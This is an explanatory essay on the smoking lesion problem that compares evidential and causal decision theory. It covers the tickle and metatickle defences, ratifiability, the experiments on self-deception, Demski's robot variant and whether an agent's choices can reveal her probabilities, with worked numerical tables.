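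Other causal theorists don't think they need a reduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces much of the hostility to causation to positivism, the view that respectable concepts must be definable by what we can observe, and replies that positivism is mistaken. I think this is the better answer. The smoker uses CDT to decide how to act on the causal opinions she has, not to find out what causes what, so the charge isn't damaging. EDT likewise takes her conditional probabilities as given. She can believe that she was born either with the lesion or without it, and give the lesion a probability of 0.5 whichever act she chooses, without first settling what causation is.

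## The 1980s and after: does self-knowledge remove the correlation?

In the 1980s several philosophers argued that a smoker who knows her own beliefs and desires would learn nothing about the lesion from lighting a cigarette. If so, P(L | S) and P(L | not-S) are equal for her, and EDT recommends smoking, as CDT does, but without using any causal notions.

### The tickle defence

The lesion presumably causes people to smoke by making them want to, and a person can notice that desire before she acts on it. The tickle defence takes its name from this kind of feeling.

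Suppose half the population wants to smoke. Of these people, 80 per cent have the lesion, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. Four-fifths of the people who want to smoke do so, at the same rate with or without the lesion, and nobody else smokes.

| | Smokes | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to smoke, lesion | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Wants to smoke, no lesion | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Doesn't want to, lesion | 0 | 0.10 |
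| Doesn't want to, no lesion | 0 | 0.40 |

These figures add up to the four probabilities in the smoker's original table, so the lesion is still much more common among smokers (0.8) than among abstainers (0.3). But among people who want to smoke, its frequency is 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.8 for those who smoke and 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8 for those who don't. Writing D for the desire,

P(L | D and S) = P(L | D and not-S) = P(L | D).

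Once the agent knows about her desire, the act gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so the desire *screens off* the act from the lesion. Smoking now has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 110 = 30 and abstaining has 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 100 = 20, so EDT recommends smoking.

Taking her desire into account leaves the value of smoking at 30 but lowers the value of abstaining from 70 to 20. The 70 was an average over all abstainers, five-sixths of whom never wanted to smoke. She does want to smoke, so even if she abstains, she can't expect to be as healthy as the average abstainer.

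CDT gives the same two values once she has noticed the desire, since her plain probability for the lesion is now also 0.8. The two theories' divisors are also the same, because 80 per cent of the people who want to smoke do so, with or without the lesion. Even if the screening off is incomplete, EDT advises smoking with these utilities as long as the difference between P(L | D and S) and P(L | D and not-S) is less than 0.1.

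Ellery Eells (1981, 1982) argued that a rational agent always has something like a tickle. This "metatickle" is a proposition about her own beliefs and desires. Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that Eells assumed a common cause can influence a rational person's choice only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act come out best. If she knows her beliefs and desires, she already has any evidence about the cause that the act could provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Terry Horgan (1981) and Huw Price (1986) with similar arguments.

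The argument also applies to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relied on the agent's beliefs and desires, and she knows what they are, her probability for the million is the same whichever boxes she takes, so EDT tells her to take both. The defence therefore appeals mainly to people who think CDT gives the right answers but want a decision theory that doesn't rely on causation. An evidentialist who wants to take one box has to explain why the defence doesn't work in Newcomb's problem.

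### Agents who do not know their own desires

Eells's agent chooses on the basis of her beliefs and desires, and knows what they are. Many people fall short of this. Lewis (1981) and John Pollock (2010), whose replies the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, argue that a theory of rational choice should advise such people too, and that EDT may advise them badly. For example, if a smoker mistakes her craving for boredom, EDT with the original probabilities recommends that she abstain. A defender could restrict EDT to ideally self-aware agents, but the rest of us would then need another theory. CDT recommends that the smoker smoke whether or not she has noticed her craving.

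EDT can also give an agent a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose the smoker is offered a free test for the lesion before she chooses, and accepting it is no evidence about whether she has the lesion. She would smoke whatever the result, because smoking is better by 10 with or without the lesion. Taking the test is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 110 = 60, but under EDT, refusing it and abstaining is worth 70. She should therefore refuse the test, and be willing to give up as much as 10 to avoid learning the result. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has a similar exercise about Newcomb's problem, in which a demon threatens to reveal what is in the box unless the agent pays £100,000. Under EDT the agent should pay, as Skyrms pointed out in 1982.

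The smoker could find examining her own desires as unwelcome as taking the test, since the value of abstaining falls to 20 if she finds that she wants to smoke. The tickle defence therefore can't rely on EDT to motivate the introspection it requires. The agent must already know her desires or have some other reason to examine them.

Paul Horwich (1987) raised a different problem, which is that an agent may know her beliefs and desires perfectly well and still not know how they produce her choices. If she isn't sure that she maximises expected utility, she may learn something new about herself from what she does.

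For example, suppose the lesion weakens people's resolve as well as making them want to smoke. Among people who want to smoke, 90 per cent of those with the lesion do so, compared with 40 per cent of those without it. As before, 80 per cent of people with the desire have the lesion. Then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of them smoke, and

P(L | D and S) = 0.72 / 0.8 = 0.9, while P(L | D and not-S) = 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4.

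The smoker has noticed her desire, but abstaining still has the higher expected utility under EDT, 60 to 20. CDT uses a probability of 0.8 for both acts, so smoking has the higher expected utility, 30 to 20.

A defender can reply that if weak resolve overrides her decision, smoking isn't something she chooses. Her options are the decisions to smoke and to abstain, and a lesion that interferes only afterwards doesn't make those decisions evidence of the lesion. This fits the common view that expected utility should rank only options under the agent's direct control. The reply is weaker if the lesion affects her reasoning, for example by making arguments for smoking seem a little more convincing. The decision is then her own, but reaching it is still a sign of the lesion, unless she can detect the bias by introspection.

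### Deliberation with feedback

To meet this kind of objection, Eells (1984) had already constructed a version of the defence in which the agent learns about herself by deliberating. Sobel (1986) describes the process in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*. The agent calculates the desirabilities of her acts, leans towards one, treats that leaning as evidence, and calculates again, until her beliefs and inclinations stop changing. Eells argued that by then her acts would no longer be evidence about anything they don't influence.

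The smoker's evidential expected utility is initially 70 for abstaining and 30 for smoking, so she leans towards abstaining. That leaning is evidence about the lesion, and once she has taken it into account, her act provides less further evidence. When the difference between P(L | S) and P(L | not-S) falls below 0.1, smoking has the higher expected utility and she starts to lean towards it. If the difference reaches zero, smoking is better by 10, whatever probability she gives the lesion.

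She reaches the causal answer because smoking dominates. Sobel grants Eells the whole process and describes a case in which no act dominates. You are in a cinema and want popcorn, but you are nearly sure it has sold out. You also believe that the cinema flashes the word "POPCORN" on the screen, too fast for you to notice, exactly when there is some to buy. You are suggestible, so you are nearly sure you will go to the lobby only if the signal influences you. Going is therefore excellent evidence that there is popcorn.

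Sobel doesn't assign exact utilities, but suppose going is worth 100 if there is popcorn and −100 if there isn't, and staying is worth −10 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't. If the chance of popcorn is 0.05, CDT values going at 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 100 = −90 and staying at −0.5. If the chance of popcorn given that you go is 0.95, EDT values going at 90 and staying at about 0. As you start to lean towards going, you become more confident that there is popcorn, which makes going look even better. In the end your act may well be independent of the popcorn, as Eells claimed, but only because you have convinced yourself that there is popcorn.

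It's fair to object that an inclination you reached by calculating is much weaker evidence of a hidden signal than an unexplained impulse, and that you might notice this and discount it. But you would need to know where the inclination came from, and repeating the calculation doesn't provide that knowledge by itself.

Huttegger thinks Eells and Jeffrey were too casual about deliberation. He finds it unclear whether the metatickle in Eells's basic argument consists of the beliefs and desires the agent starts with or ones she acquires while deliberating. He also asks how her final beliefs and desires, which Jeffrey thought were the basis for her choice, relate to her initial ones. He accepts an argument by Skyrms that the kind of deliberation Eells and Jeffrey had in mind doesn't reliably make causal and evidential decision theory agree. Huttegger drops one of the assumptions Eells and Jeffrey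 shared and builds models in which deliberation does make the theories agree. In his view, they then conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective, like the smoker with weak resolve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that they may also disagree if a predictor knows more about how the agent decides than she does.

Even complete agreement about what to do might not satisfy a causal theorist. Sobel (1994) objected that EDT's reasons are wrong even when its advice is right. Under EDT, the self-aware smoker smokes because she has no more bad news to avoid, but a causal theorist would say that avoiding bad news was never a reason to abstain.

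### Jeffrey's ratifiability

Jeffrey tried changing EDT's rule instead. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he discussed the proposal that an agent should make only *ratifiable* decisions, ones that still look best when she supposes she has finally made them. Sobel quotes his advice to "choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

Let *a*\* be the final decision to do *a*, as distinct from doing it. The decision is ratifiable if, for every alternative *b*,

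des(*a* | *a*\*) ≥ des(*b* | *a*\*).

In this formula, the weight on a state *s* when evaluating *b* is P(*s* | *b* and *a*\*), so the weights for each act sum to one under each supposed decision. To calculate them, the agent must give some probability to deciding on *a* but doing *b*. This could happen because of a stroke, for example, but not because she changes her mind, since the decision is supposed to be final.

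For the smoker, suppose that her decision carries all the evidence about the lesion, so that a slip in carrying it out adds none.

| Supposed decision | Probability of lesion | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| To smoke | 0.8 | 30 | 20 |
| To abstain | 0.3 | 80 | 70 |

Jeffrey's original rule compares the 30 in the top row with the 70 in the bottom row, whereas ratifiability compares only values in the same row. Smoking is better whether she has decided to smoke or to abstain, so only the decision to smoke is ratifiable. She gets the causal answer because she compares the two acts using the same probability of having the lesion.

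The method fails if slips between decision and act are also evidence. Jeffrey applied it to two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. Each would serve less time by confessing, whatever the other did, but each would serve four years if both confessed and one year if neither did. Each thinks the other will probably choose as he does. Bas van Fraassen suggested to Jeffrey that anything that stopped one prisoner from confessing after he had decided to might well stop the other too. A prisoner who supposes he has decided to confess then expects four years if he confesses and one year if he doesn't. Confessing is therefore no longer ratifiable, although Jeffrey was sure it was still the right choice. While finishing the book, he gave up the claim that ratifiability solves all such problems.

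Sobel found van Fraassen's case hard to believe, since a stroke that silences one prisoner is unlikely to silence the other at the same time. The smoking case has a more plausible version, because a lesion that affects whether people carry out their decisions could serve as the common cause of slips. Suppose the probability of the lesion is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.3 if she abstains, whatever she has decided. The expected utilities in both rows of the table are then 30 for smoking and 70 for abstaining, so only abstaining is ratifiable.

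Sobel's counterexample again uses the popcorn case. If you had decided to stay in your seat and found yourself going to the lobby anyway, you would suspect that the hidden signal was the cause, so going would look better than staying. The decision to stay therefore isn't ratifiable, even though you are nearly sure there is no popcorn. The decision to go can be ratifiable, because supposing you have made it leads you to expect popcorn.

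Some problems have no ratifiable decision. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* retells a story in which a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people very well, has already committed to waiting in the city where he expects the man to go. If the man supposes he has decided on Aleppo, Damascus looks safer, and vice versa.

### Cold water and good news

People may choose an act for the news it brings, though causal theorists often treat this as an obvious mistake. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that are signs of good outcomes without causing them. In the first of their two experiments, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water before and after physical exercise. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the researchers told the students that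 the study was about the psychological and medical side of athletics. They also misled some students into thinking that bearing the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of good health, and others into thinking that bearing it for less time was.

The students tended to shift in whichever direction they thought was the good sign, and most of them denied having tried to. Shifting did not improve their hearts, so they behaved rather like a smoker who abstains to look healthy to herself. Their behaviour doesn't show that they were rational, and EDT is a theory about what people should do.

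The denials may be more relevant to the tickle defence than the shifts are. A student who knows she is keeping her arm in the water to get a good result can't take the result as evidence of a healthy heart, because her motive explains it. To that extent the experiment supports Eells, since an agent who was fully aware of her motives would get no reassurance from keeping her arm in longer. But it also supports Lewis's reply, because it suggests that ordinary people often lack the self-knowledge Eells requires.

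Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, describe this kind of self-deception as treating one's own intervention as an observation. They proposed that people can do this only when the situation is imprecise enough to leave them leeway, and tested the idea in four experiments with a dot-tracking task. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, model self-deception as signalling to oneself. They contrast the view that it is only biased judgement with the view that one part of the self manipulates what another part believes.

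The "voter's illusion" in Quattrone and Tversky's title concerns a more ordinary case, in which someone treats her own decision to vote as a sign of what like-minded people will do. In an exercise in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a voter values her candidate's victory at 100, defeat at −100, and the effort of voting at −1. The chance that a single vote decides the election is about 0.0001, so the causal benefit of voting is about 0.02, far too small to justify the effort. But she thinks that 1 or 2 per cent of her candidate's supporters will reach the same decision as she does, for the same reasons. Under EDT, she should vote if learning that she votes raises the probability of victory by more than half a percentage point, which it easily could in a close election. Knowing her own desires might not remove this correlation, since she may be unsure what they will lead her to decide,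 and the others are reasoning from the same considerations.

### An agent that knows it follows EDT

Arif Ahmed defends EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He argues that medical cases like the smoking lesion don't refute it, because an agent who knows her own inclinations will usually learn nothing more about her condition from her act. But he favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem. These positions are compatible if the predictor can detect something about the agent that she can't detect in herself, so that her choice is still evidence of the prediction after she has examined her desires. Ahmed also argues against CDT directly, partly using cases that involve determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that some of his objections rely on a controversial principle for judging whole sequences of choices. On the more common view, a sequence is rational if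 each choice in it is rational when the agent makes it.

Demski (2017), in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, questions whether the smoking problem makes sense for an agent that follows EDT. The problem assumes that people with the lesion smoke more. But if everyone follows EDT and EDT recommends abstaining, everyone abstains, with or without the lesion. Suppose each agent occasionally picks an act at random, so that P(S) isn't zero. The few who smoke are then no more likely than anyone else to have the lesion, so P(L | S) = P(L) = 0.5. Smoking is worth 60 and abstaining 50, so EDT recommends smoking. Once agents choose to smoke, the few who abstain do so at random, so there is still no correlation and smoking remains better.

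A critic could answer that the agent lives in a population that doesn't follow EDT, and that the statistics come from that population. But if she knows that she decides differently from those people, she has less reason to apply their statistics to herself. The correlation is a problem for her only if the lesion could influence her choice in a way she doesn't know about.

Demski therefore constructs a case with that kind of ignorance. A factory has built equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. Both types value being destroyed at −100. A hunter destroys all the smoke-lovers, whether or not they smoke. The part of each robot that calculates expected utility uses the robot's own utilities, but the part that holds its beliefs has no access to them. This rules out the tickle defence, because a robot can't notice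 that it likes smoking.

Under EDT, smoke-lovers smoke more often than the other robots, but not always. If they smoked no more often than the others, smoking would be no evidence of being a smoke-lover, so they would all choose to smoke. If they all smoked, smoking would be nearly conclusive evidence of coming destruction, so they would all stop. The other robots smoke only when they act at random, and a commenter on the post calculated that, with equal numbers of each type, smoke-lovers must smoke 1.5 times as often. A robot that smokes then has a 0.6 chance of being a smoke-lover, so a smoke-lover values smoking at 10 − 60 = −50. Not smoking is also worth about −100 × 0.5 = −50, so the smoke-lover is indifferent. If the random rate is 1 per cent, smoke-lovers smoke only 1.5 per cent of the time.

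CDT keeps the probability of being a smoke-lover at 0.5 and gives a smoke-lover an expected utility of −40 for smoking and −50 for not smoking. The smoke-lover therefore always smokes, which seems right, because the hunter comes for it either way. Demski thinks CDT may be a correction for agents that can't condition on everything that goes into their decisions, removing correlations that would disappear if they could condition on all of it. He admits that the robots are badly designed, but thinks their ignorance is a reasonable model of how little people know about their own values, and a realistic extrapolation of AI systems at the time.

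Another commenter argued that the robots' calculation is inconsistent. A smoke-lover gives some probability to belonging to the other type, but still uses a smoke-lover's utilities when it considers that possibility. A robot that is unsure of its utilities should use each type's utilities in the case where it belongs to that type. Both types would then do the same calculation and make the same choice, so the choice would be no evidence about type. With equal numbers of each type, smoking is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and not smoking is worth −50, so every robot smokes and EDT agrees with CDT. But this changes the problem, since robots that dislike smoking now smoke too. The original robots are odd because their decisions depend on something their beliefs leave out, and it is hard to say what such an agent ought to do.

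The same discussion includes a case that EDT handles correctly, although it can appear not to. An agent can attempt a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The chance of success is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 99 per cent, and a calculation that reduces the payoff by 10 would reveal which. An EDT agent conditions on everything it knows, including the fact that it hasn't done the calculation. Attempting the mission immediately is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450, whereas calculating first, and attempting the mission only if the result is favourable, is worth 34.5. EDT would seem to recommend skipping the calculation only if the agent ignored that fact and took its attempt as evidence of a 99 per cent chance, on the grounds that agents normally attempt the mission only after a favourable calculation.

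All these defences accept that the smoker should smoke and try to show that EDT implies this too. DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, shares the intuition that she should smoke but denies that the intuition is itself a reason for choosing a decision theory. It seems to rest on the principle that we shouldn't choose acts in order to get good news. DiGiovanni also has a strong intuition that someone who plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of herself should cooperate, which looks like choosing an act for the news it brings. If no other account of why she should cooperate holds up, and the independent case for EDT is strong enough, one might have to accept choosing acts for the sake of news. An evidentialist who accepted this would no longer need the tickle defence and, if the smoker really couldn't detect her own desire, could say that she should abstain.

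## 1987 to 2018: can choices reveal the probabilities an agent uses?

The tickle defence depends on whether P(L | S) and P(L | not-S) are equal for a smoker who knows her own desires. One way to find out an agent's probabilities is to watch what she chooses. If she prefers a bet that pays £10 for rain to one that pays £10 for dry weather, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. Savage and Bolker both proved theorems that derive probabilities from preferences in this way. But many sets of weights sum to one and lead to exactly the same choices, so an observer needs more than her choices to tell which set she uses.

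### The same bets from different beliefs

In the variant where the lesion has a probability of 0.5 whatever the agent does, smoking is worth 60 and abstaining 50. She could instead give the lesion a probability of 0.8, with her utilities multiplied by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 where the lesion is present and by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 where it is absent.

| | Lesion | No lesion | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
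| *First description: probability* | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Smoking | 10 | 110 | 60 |
| Abstaining | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| *Second description: probability* | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Smoking | 6.25 | 275 | 60 |
| Abstaining | 0 | 250 | 50 |

Each state contributes its probability times its utility to an act's expected utility, so raising one and lowering the other in proportion leaves the total unchanged. The two descriptions also agree about every bet on the lesion that anyone could offer her. Baccelli (2019) explains in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* that the same rescaling works for any new probabilities P′ that give every state some chance, if we multiply the utilities in each state *s* by P(*s*)/P′(*s*).

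Savage's theorem gives a single probability distribution only because he assumes that a consequence has the same utility in every state. An agent can satisfy all his axioms and still fit the second description. The axioms require her to rank prizes in the same order and take the same risks with them in every state, but they allow a prize to be worth more to her in one state than in another. In the second description, everything is worth four times as much to her if she doesn't have the lesion.

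Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) pointed out in *State-Dependent Utilities* that people can disagree about what counts as the same prize, even with Savage's convention. Suppose a dollar will buy 100 yen if one party wins an election and 200 yen if the other does. An investor whose utility is proportional to money is indifferent between a bet that pays $100 if the first party wins and a bet that pays $100 if the second wins. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks the parties are equally likely to win. But if a yen is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think the first party is twice as likely to win, because the first bet pays 10,000 yen and the second pays 20,000.

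Choices reveal even less about how bad she thinks cancer is, because an agent who can't influence the lesion never has to trade its badness against anything else. If we subtract another 1,000 from the utility of each world with the lesion, smoking and abstaining each lose 500 and smoking still leads by 10.

### Ranking propositions instead of bets

Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions by desirability, including propositions about her own acts. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* names three axioms for such rankings: Averaging, Impartiality and Continuity. Impartiality is the axiom that lets us learn about probabilities from the ranking. Suppose A, B and C are mutually incompatible, A and B are equally desirable, and C is more desirable. If "A or C" is as desirable as "B or C", then A and B must be equally probable, because C raises the average more when joined to the less probable of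 the two. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result whichever C we use.

This test compares propositions that are equally desirable. For propositions that differ in desirability, the ranking leaves some freedom, and Bolker and Jeffrey worked out how much. The same preferences fit the new quantities

P′(X) = P(X) × (*c* × des(X) + *d*)

des′(X) = (*a* × des(X) + *b*) / (*c* × des(X) + *d*)

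if the four constants meet three conditions. First, *c* × des(X) + *d* must be positive for every X with positive probability, since otherwise some new probabilities would be zero or negative. Second, it must equal 1 for a proposition that is true in every world, so that the new probabilities sum to one. In the smoker's original table such a proposition has a desirability of 54, her expected utility before she decides, so 54*c* + *d* = 1. Third, *ad* − *bc* must be positive, which keeps the ranking in the same order.

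Take *c* = 0.005 and *d* = 0.73, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

| World | Old probability | Old desirability | Multiply probability by | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and L | 0.32 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.2496 | 12.8 |
| S and not-L | 0.08 | 110 | 1.28 | 0.1024 | 85.9 |
| not-S and L | 0.18 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.1314 | 0 |
| not-S and not-L | 0.42 | 100 | 1.23 | 0.5166 | 81.3 |

The new probabilities sum to one. P(S) has fallen from 0.4 to 0.352, P(L | S) from 0.8 to about 0.71, and P(L | not-S) from 0.3 to about 0.20. The desirability of smoking has risen from 30 to 34.1 and that of abstaining has fallen from 70 to 64.8, so abstaining still ranks higher. These desirabilities changed only because the probabilities that divide Bolker's raw totals changed; the totals are still 12 for smoking and 42 for abstaining.

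Other constants can change the probabilities more. In this table *c* can be anything between −1/56 and 1/54, so P(L | S) can be anything between about 0.27 and 1. The theorem strictly applies only when the agent can always divide propositions more finely. With just four worlds, her ranking constrains the probabilities even less.

The change can also create a correlation. In the variant where smoking and the lesion are independent, the same *c* and *d* change the probability of the lesion from 0.5 for both smokers and abstainers to about 0.379 for smokers and 0.372 for abstainers. So her preferences among propositions don't settle whether she regards smoking as evidence of the lesion. This is awkward for a defender of EDT who wants to show that self-knowledge removes the correlation completely and who also thinks that probabilities only summarise preferences.

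The freedom disappears if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. For any *c* other than zero, some proposition would then be good or bad enough to make *c* × des(X) + *d* negative, so *c* must be 0 and *d* must be 1. The probabilities are then unique, and only the unit and zero point of desirability remain arbitrary. Removing just one limit isn't enough. If desirability has a lower limit but no upper one, for example, *c* can still be positive. Few people would accept that desirability is unlimited in both directions merely to make their probabilities unique.

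### Bets by someone who can influence the result

Economists have looked for the missing information in cases where the agent can influence the state. They call such cases moral hazard, a term from insurance, where someone with generous fire cover may take less care or even burn down her house. Drèze (1987), in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, presents a theory he had developed in his 1958 thesis and a 1961 article. His example is an archer at the Olympics who doesn't care whether a $100 prize depends on his winning, on his losing, or on a coin landing heads. He might still care if the prize were $100,000. He might miss on purpose if the prize depended on his losing, or winning might change his life so much that money meant something different to him afterwards.

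Drèze lets the agent choose between bets and also choose when to learn which bet she has. Suppose smoking raises the probability of the lesion from 0.3 to 0.8, the lesion is harmless, and the agent neither enjoys nor dislikes smoking. If a bet gives her 100 units of utility when she has the lesion, she smokes, and the bet is worth 80. If it gives her 100 when she doesn't have the lesion, she abstains, and it is worth 70. Now let a coin toss decide which bet she gets. If she sees the result before she acts, the arrangement is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 70 = 75. If the toss comes after the lesion has or hasn't developed, she has an even chance of getting 100 whether or not she has the lesion, so it is worth only 50.

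An agent with no influence wouldn't care about the timing, and Anscombe and Aumann had made that indifference an axiom in 1963. Drèze replaced it with a weaker one, that she never strictly prefers the later toss. Together with the other standard axioms, this implies that she ranks bets by

V(*f*) = max Σ *p*(*s*) × U(*f*(*s*)),

where *f*(*s*) is the prize in state *s* and the maximum is over a set of probability distributions. Each distribution sums to one. In the example, the set contains every probability of the lesion from 0.3 to 0.8.

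Baccelli shows that observers can represent such behaviour in Savage's framework, but that the agent will usually violate the sure-thing principle. In his example, a manager can decide whether her own employee gets promoted, but can't affect a stranger's promotion, which has a probability of one half.

| Bet | Both promoted | Stranger only | Employee only | Neither | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
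| *f* | $50 | $0 | $40 | $30 | $45, by promoting |
| *g* | $0 | $50 | $40 | $30 | $40, by not promoting |
| *f*′ | $50 | $0 | $10 | $100 | $50, by not promoting |
| *g*′ | $0 | $50 | $10 | $100 | $75, by not promoting |

She prefers *f* to *g* but *g*′ to *f*′, although the bets in each pair differ only if the stranger gets promoted, and they differ in the same way in both pairs. Under the sure-thing principle, she should ignore the payoffs that the bets in each pair share, but she can't, because those payoffs affect whether it is worth promoting her employee.

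However, an observer who sees only bets can't be sure that such an agent has any influence. Drèze's formula uses the best distribution for each bet, whereas a well-known rule for cautious agents, who are unsure which distribution is right, uses the worst. Baccelli points out that an optimist who judges each bet by the best distribution would behave just like an agent who could bring that distribution about.

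### How influence fixes the scale

If the agent does have influence, her bets can reveal how much money is worth to her in each state. Suppose a pound is worth only a quarter as much to her when she has the lesion. While a bet makes her want to smoke, she will give up £1 in the no-lesion state for another £1 in the lesion state, because 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 × 1. An observer who assumed a pound was worth the same to her in both states would infer a probability of 0.5 for the lesion.

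But the observer can also look for the point where she changes her mind about smoking. If the prize with the lesion is £100, she stops wanting to smoke once the prize without it exceeds £25. Beyond that point she will give up only about 11p of the no-lesion prize for another £1 of the lesion prize, so the observer can detect the switch without seeing whether she smokes. Because she switches at £25 rather than £100, he can infer that pounds are worth four times as much to her without the lesion. Correcting for this changes his probability estimate from 0.5 to 0.8.

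Drèze has to assume that the agent cares about her unobserved act only for its influence on the states' probabilities. If the smoker enjoyed smoking, she would switch later and mislead the observer. He also relies on a coin whose probabilities everyone already knows. The agent must also be able to produce as many independent probability distributions as there are states. Drèze and Rustichini, in a 2004 survey for the *Handbook of Utility Theory*, took this to mean that she must be able to influence every state, but Baccelli shows that influencing every state isn't enough.

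His counterexample has three states, two of which always have equal probabilities. Suppose the lesion can be in the left lung or the right, and smoking changes the probabilities of "left", "none" and "right" from 0.15, 0.7 and 0.15 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The agent influences all three probabilities. But her bets would fit probabilities of 0.075, 0.7 and 0.225 if she abstains and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 if she smokes equally well, if we double her utilities for "left" and multiply those for "right" by two-thirds. Her choices can't show whether a lesion in the right lung is as likely as one in the left or three times as likely, because nothing she can do changes the ratio of the two probabilities.

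### Watching the act as well as the bet

Edi Karni assumes that the observer can see the act too. His agent chooses between pairs of an act and a bet, such as "smoke, and get £20 if you have the lesion" and "abstain, and get £30 if you don't". This lets him include acts that the agent likes or dislikes for their own sake. In *Subjective Expected Utility Theory without States of the World* (Karni 2005, published in 2006), he uses no list of states. He derives unique probabilities that depend on the act, and a utility function over combinations of wealth and effects, where an effect is a result such as having the lesion.

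Suppose, for simplicity, that the smoker's utility is proportional to money in each state, though a pound may be worth more to her in one state than in the other. Start with two pairs between which she is indifferent, one involving smoking and the other abstaining. If we add £1 to what she gets if she smokes and has the lesion, then to restore her indifference we must add 0.8/0.3, or about £2.67, to what she gets if she abstains and has it. How much she values a pound when she has the lesion doesn't affect this ratio, because both payments come in that state. For payments she gets without the lesion, adding £1 if she smokes requires adding 0.2/0.7, or about 29p, if she abstains.

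The observer now knows that P(L | S) is 8/3 times P(L | not-S), and that 1 − P(L | S) is 2/7 times 1 − P(L | not-S). The only solution is P(L | S) = 0.8 and P(L | not-S) = 0.3. Requiring the weights for each act to sum to one therefore helps to fix the probabilities here, because the observer can compare acts whose weights differ. He must still assume that a pound is worth the same to someone with the lesion whether or not she smoked to get it, and that the size of a bet doesn't affect her probabilities.

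If the lesion is inborn and the agent follows CDT, £1 always balances £1. Both equations then reduce to the two probabilities being equal, so any value from 0 to 1 fits. Drèze and Rustichini acknowledge that the approach does not work for states the agent cannot influence, such as the weather. Yet an agent who follows EDT would ask for £2.67 and 29p even if she were certain the lesion was inborn, because she would still weight the lesion by 0.8 and 0.3. Her choices would match those of a CDT agent who thought smoking caused the lesion, so in such cases the method can recover an agent's weights but not her reasons for using them.

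Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008) adds choices between plans that depend on information the agent will receive. A smoker might plan to abstain if a scan shows a shadow and to smoke otherwise. If she updates by Bayes' rule, such choices determine a unique prior distribution and a set of later distributions, one for each act. According to Baccelli, the prior in the version published in 2011 is over the signals she might receive, not the events she can influence.

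Baccelli objects that all these probabilities mix the agent's beliefs about the world with her beliefs about her own powers. An observer who wanted to use her opinion about the lesion would have trouble separating it from her beliefs about her powers. The objection matters less to someone who only wants to know how she evaluates her acts, since 0.8 and 0.3 are exactly the weights she uses.

### Preferences over interventions

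An observer can find out what an agent thinks causes what by asking how she would bet after someone else had set a variable. Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, has the agent first pick a policy that sets some variables and leaves the rest to nature, and then bet on the rest. Schenone contrasts betting on a man's earnings after learning that he chose to get a degree with betting on them after forcing him to get one.

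One variable *causes* another, in his sense, if changing the first while a policy fixes all the others would change how the agent bets on the second. Suppose smoking and the lesion are the only variables. If the agent thinks the lesion is inborn, she bets as if its probability is 0.8 after learning that someone has chosen to smoke, but 0.5 after forcing someone to smoke. If she thinks smoking causes the lesion, she uses 0.8 in both cases. Agents who follow EDT and agents who follow CDT can both bet in these ways, so the bets show an agent's causal beliefs but not her decision rule.

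Schenone's three main axioms connect these causes with probabilities. The first is that there are no causal loops. The second is that a variable's direct causes always carry some information about it that other variables can't replace. The third is that if neither of two variables causes the other, then once the agent knows the causes of both, learning one gives her no further information about the other. Given his background assumptions, Schenone proves that these axioms hold exactly when a single causal graph represents the agent's beliefs under every policy.

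With a fourth axiom, her beliefs after an intervention can be calculated from her ordinary probabilities and the graph using Pearl's formulas. The axiom requires that once she knows the values of all of a variable's causes, it makes no difference to her beliefs about that variable whether she observed those values or somebody set them. In the July 2024 revision, Schenone still makes this a separate, final axiom.

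His background assumptions are strong. The list of variables must include every possible common cause, if necessary as an "unknown but possibly existing variable". He also assumes that money is worth the same to the agent in every state and under every policy, so he doesn't solve the problem of state-dependent utility. If a pound were worth a quarter as much to her with the lesion, an observer would misread her probability of 0.8 as 0.5. But if forcing someone to smoke changed the odds she accepts, and the policy didn't change what a pound is worth to her, the change would have to come from her probabilities. An observer can therefore learn that she thinks smoking causes the lesion without knowing how probable she thinks the lesion is.

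### Evidence other than choices

Besides observing someone's choices, we can also learn what she believes by asking her or finding out what she has read. If the smoker knows that half the population has an inborn lesion, and has learned nothing that distinguishes her from anyone else, then 0.5 is a better guess at her probability than 0.8, even though both fit her bets.

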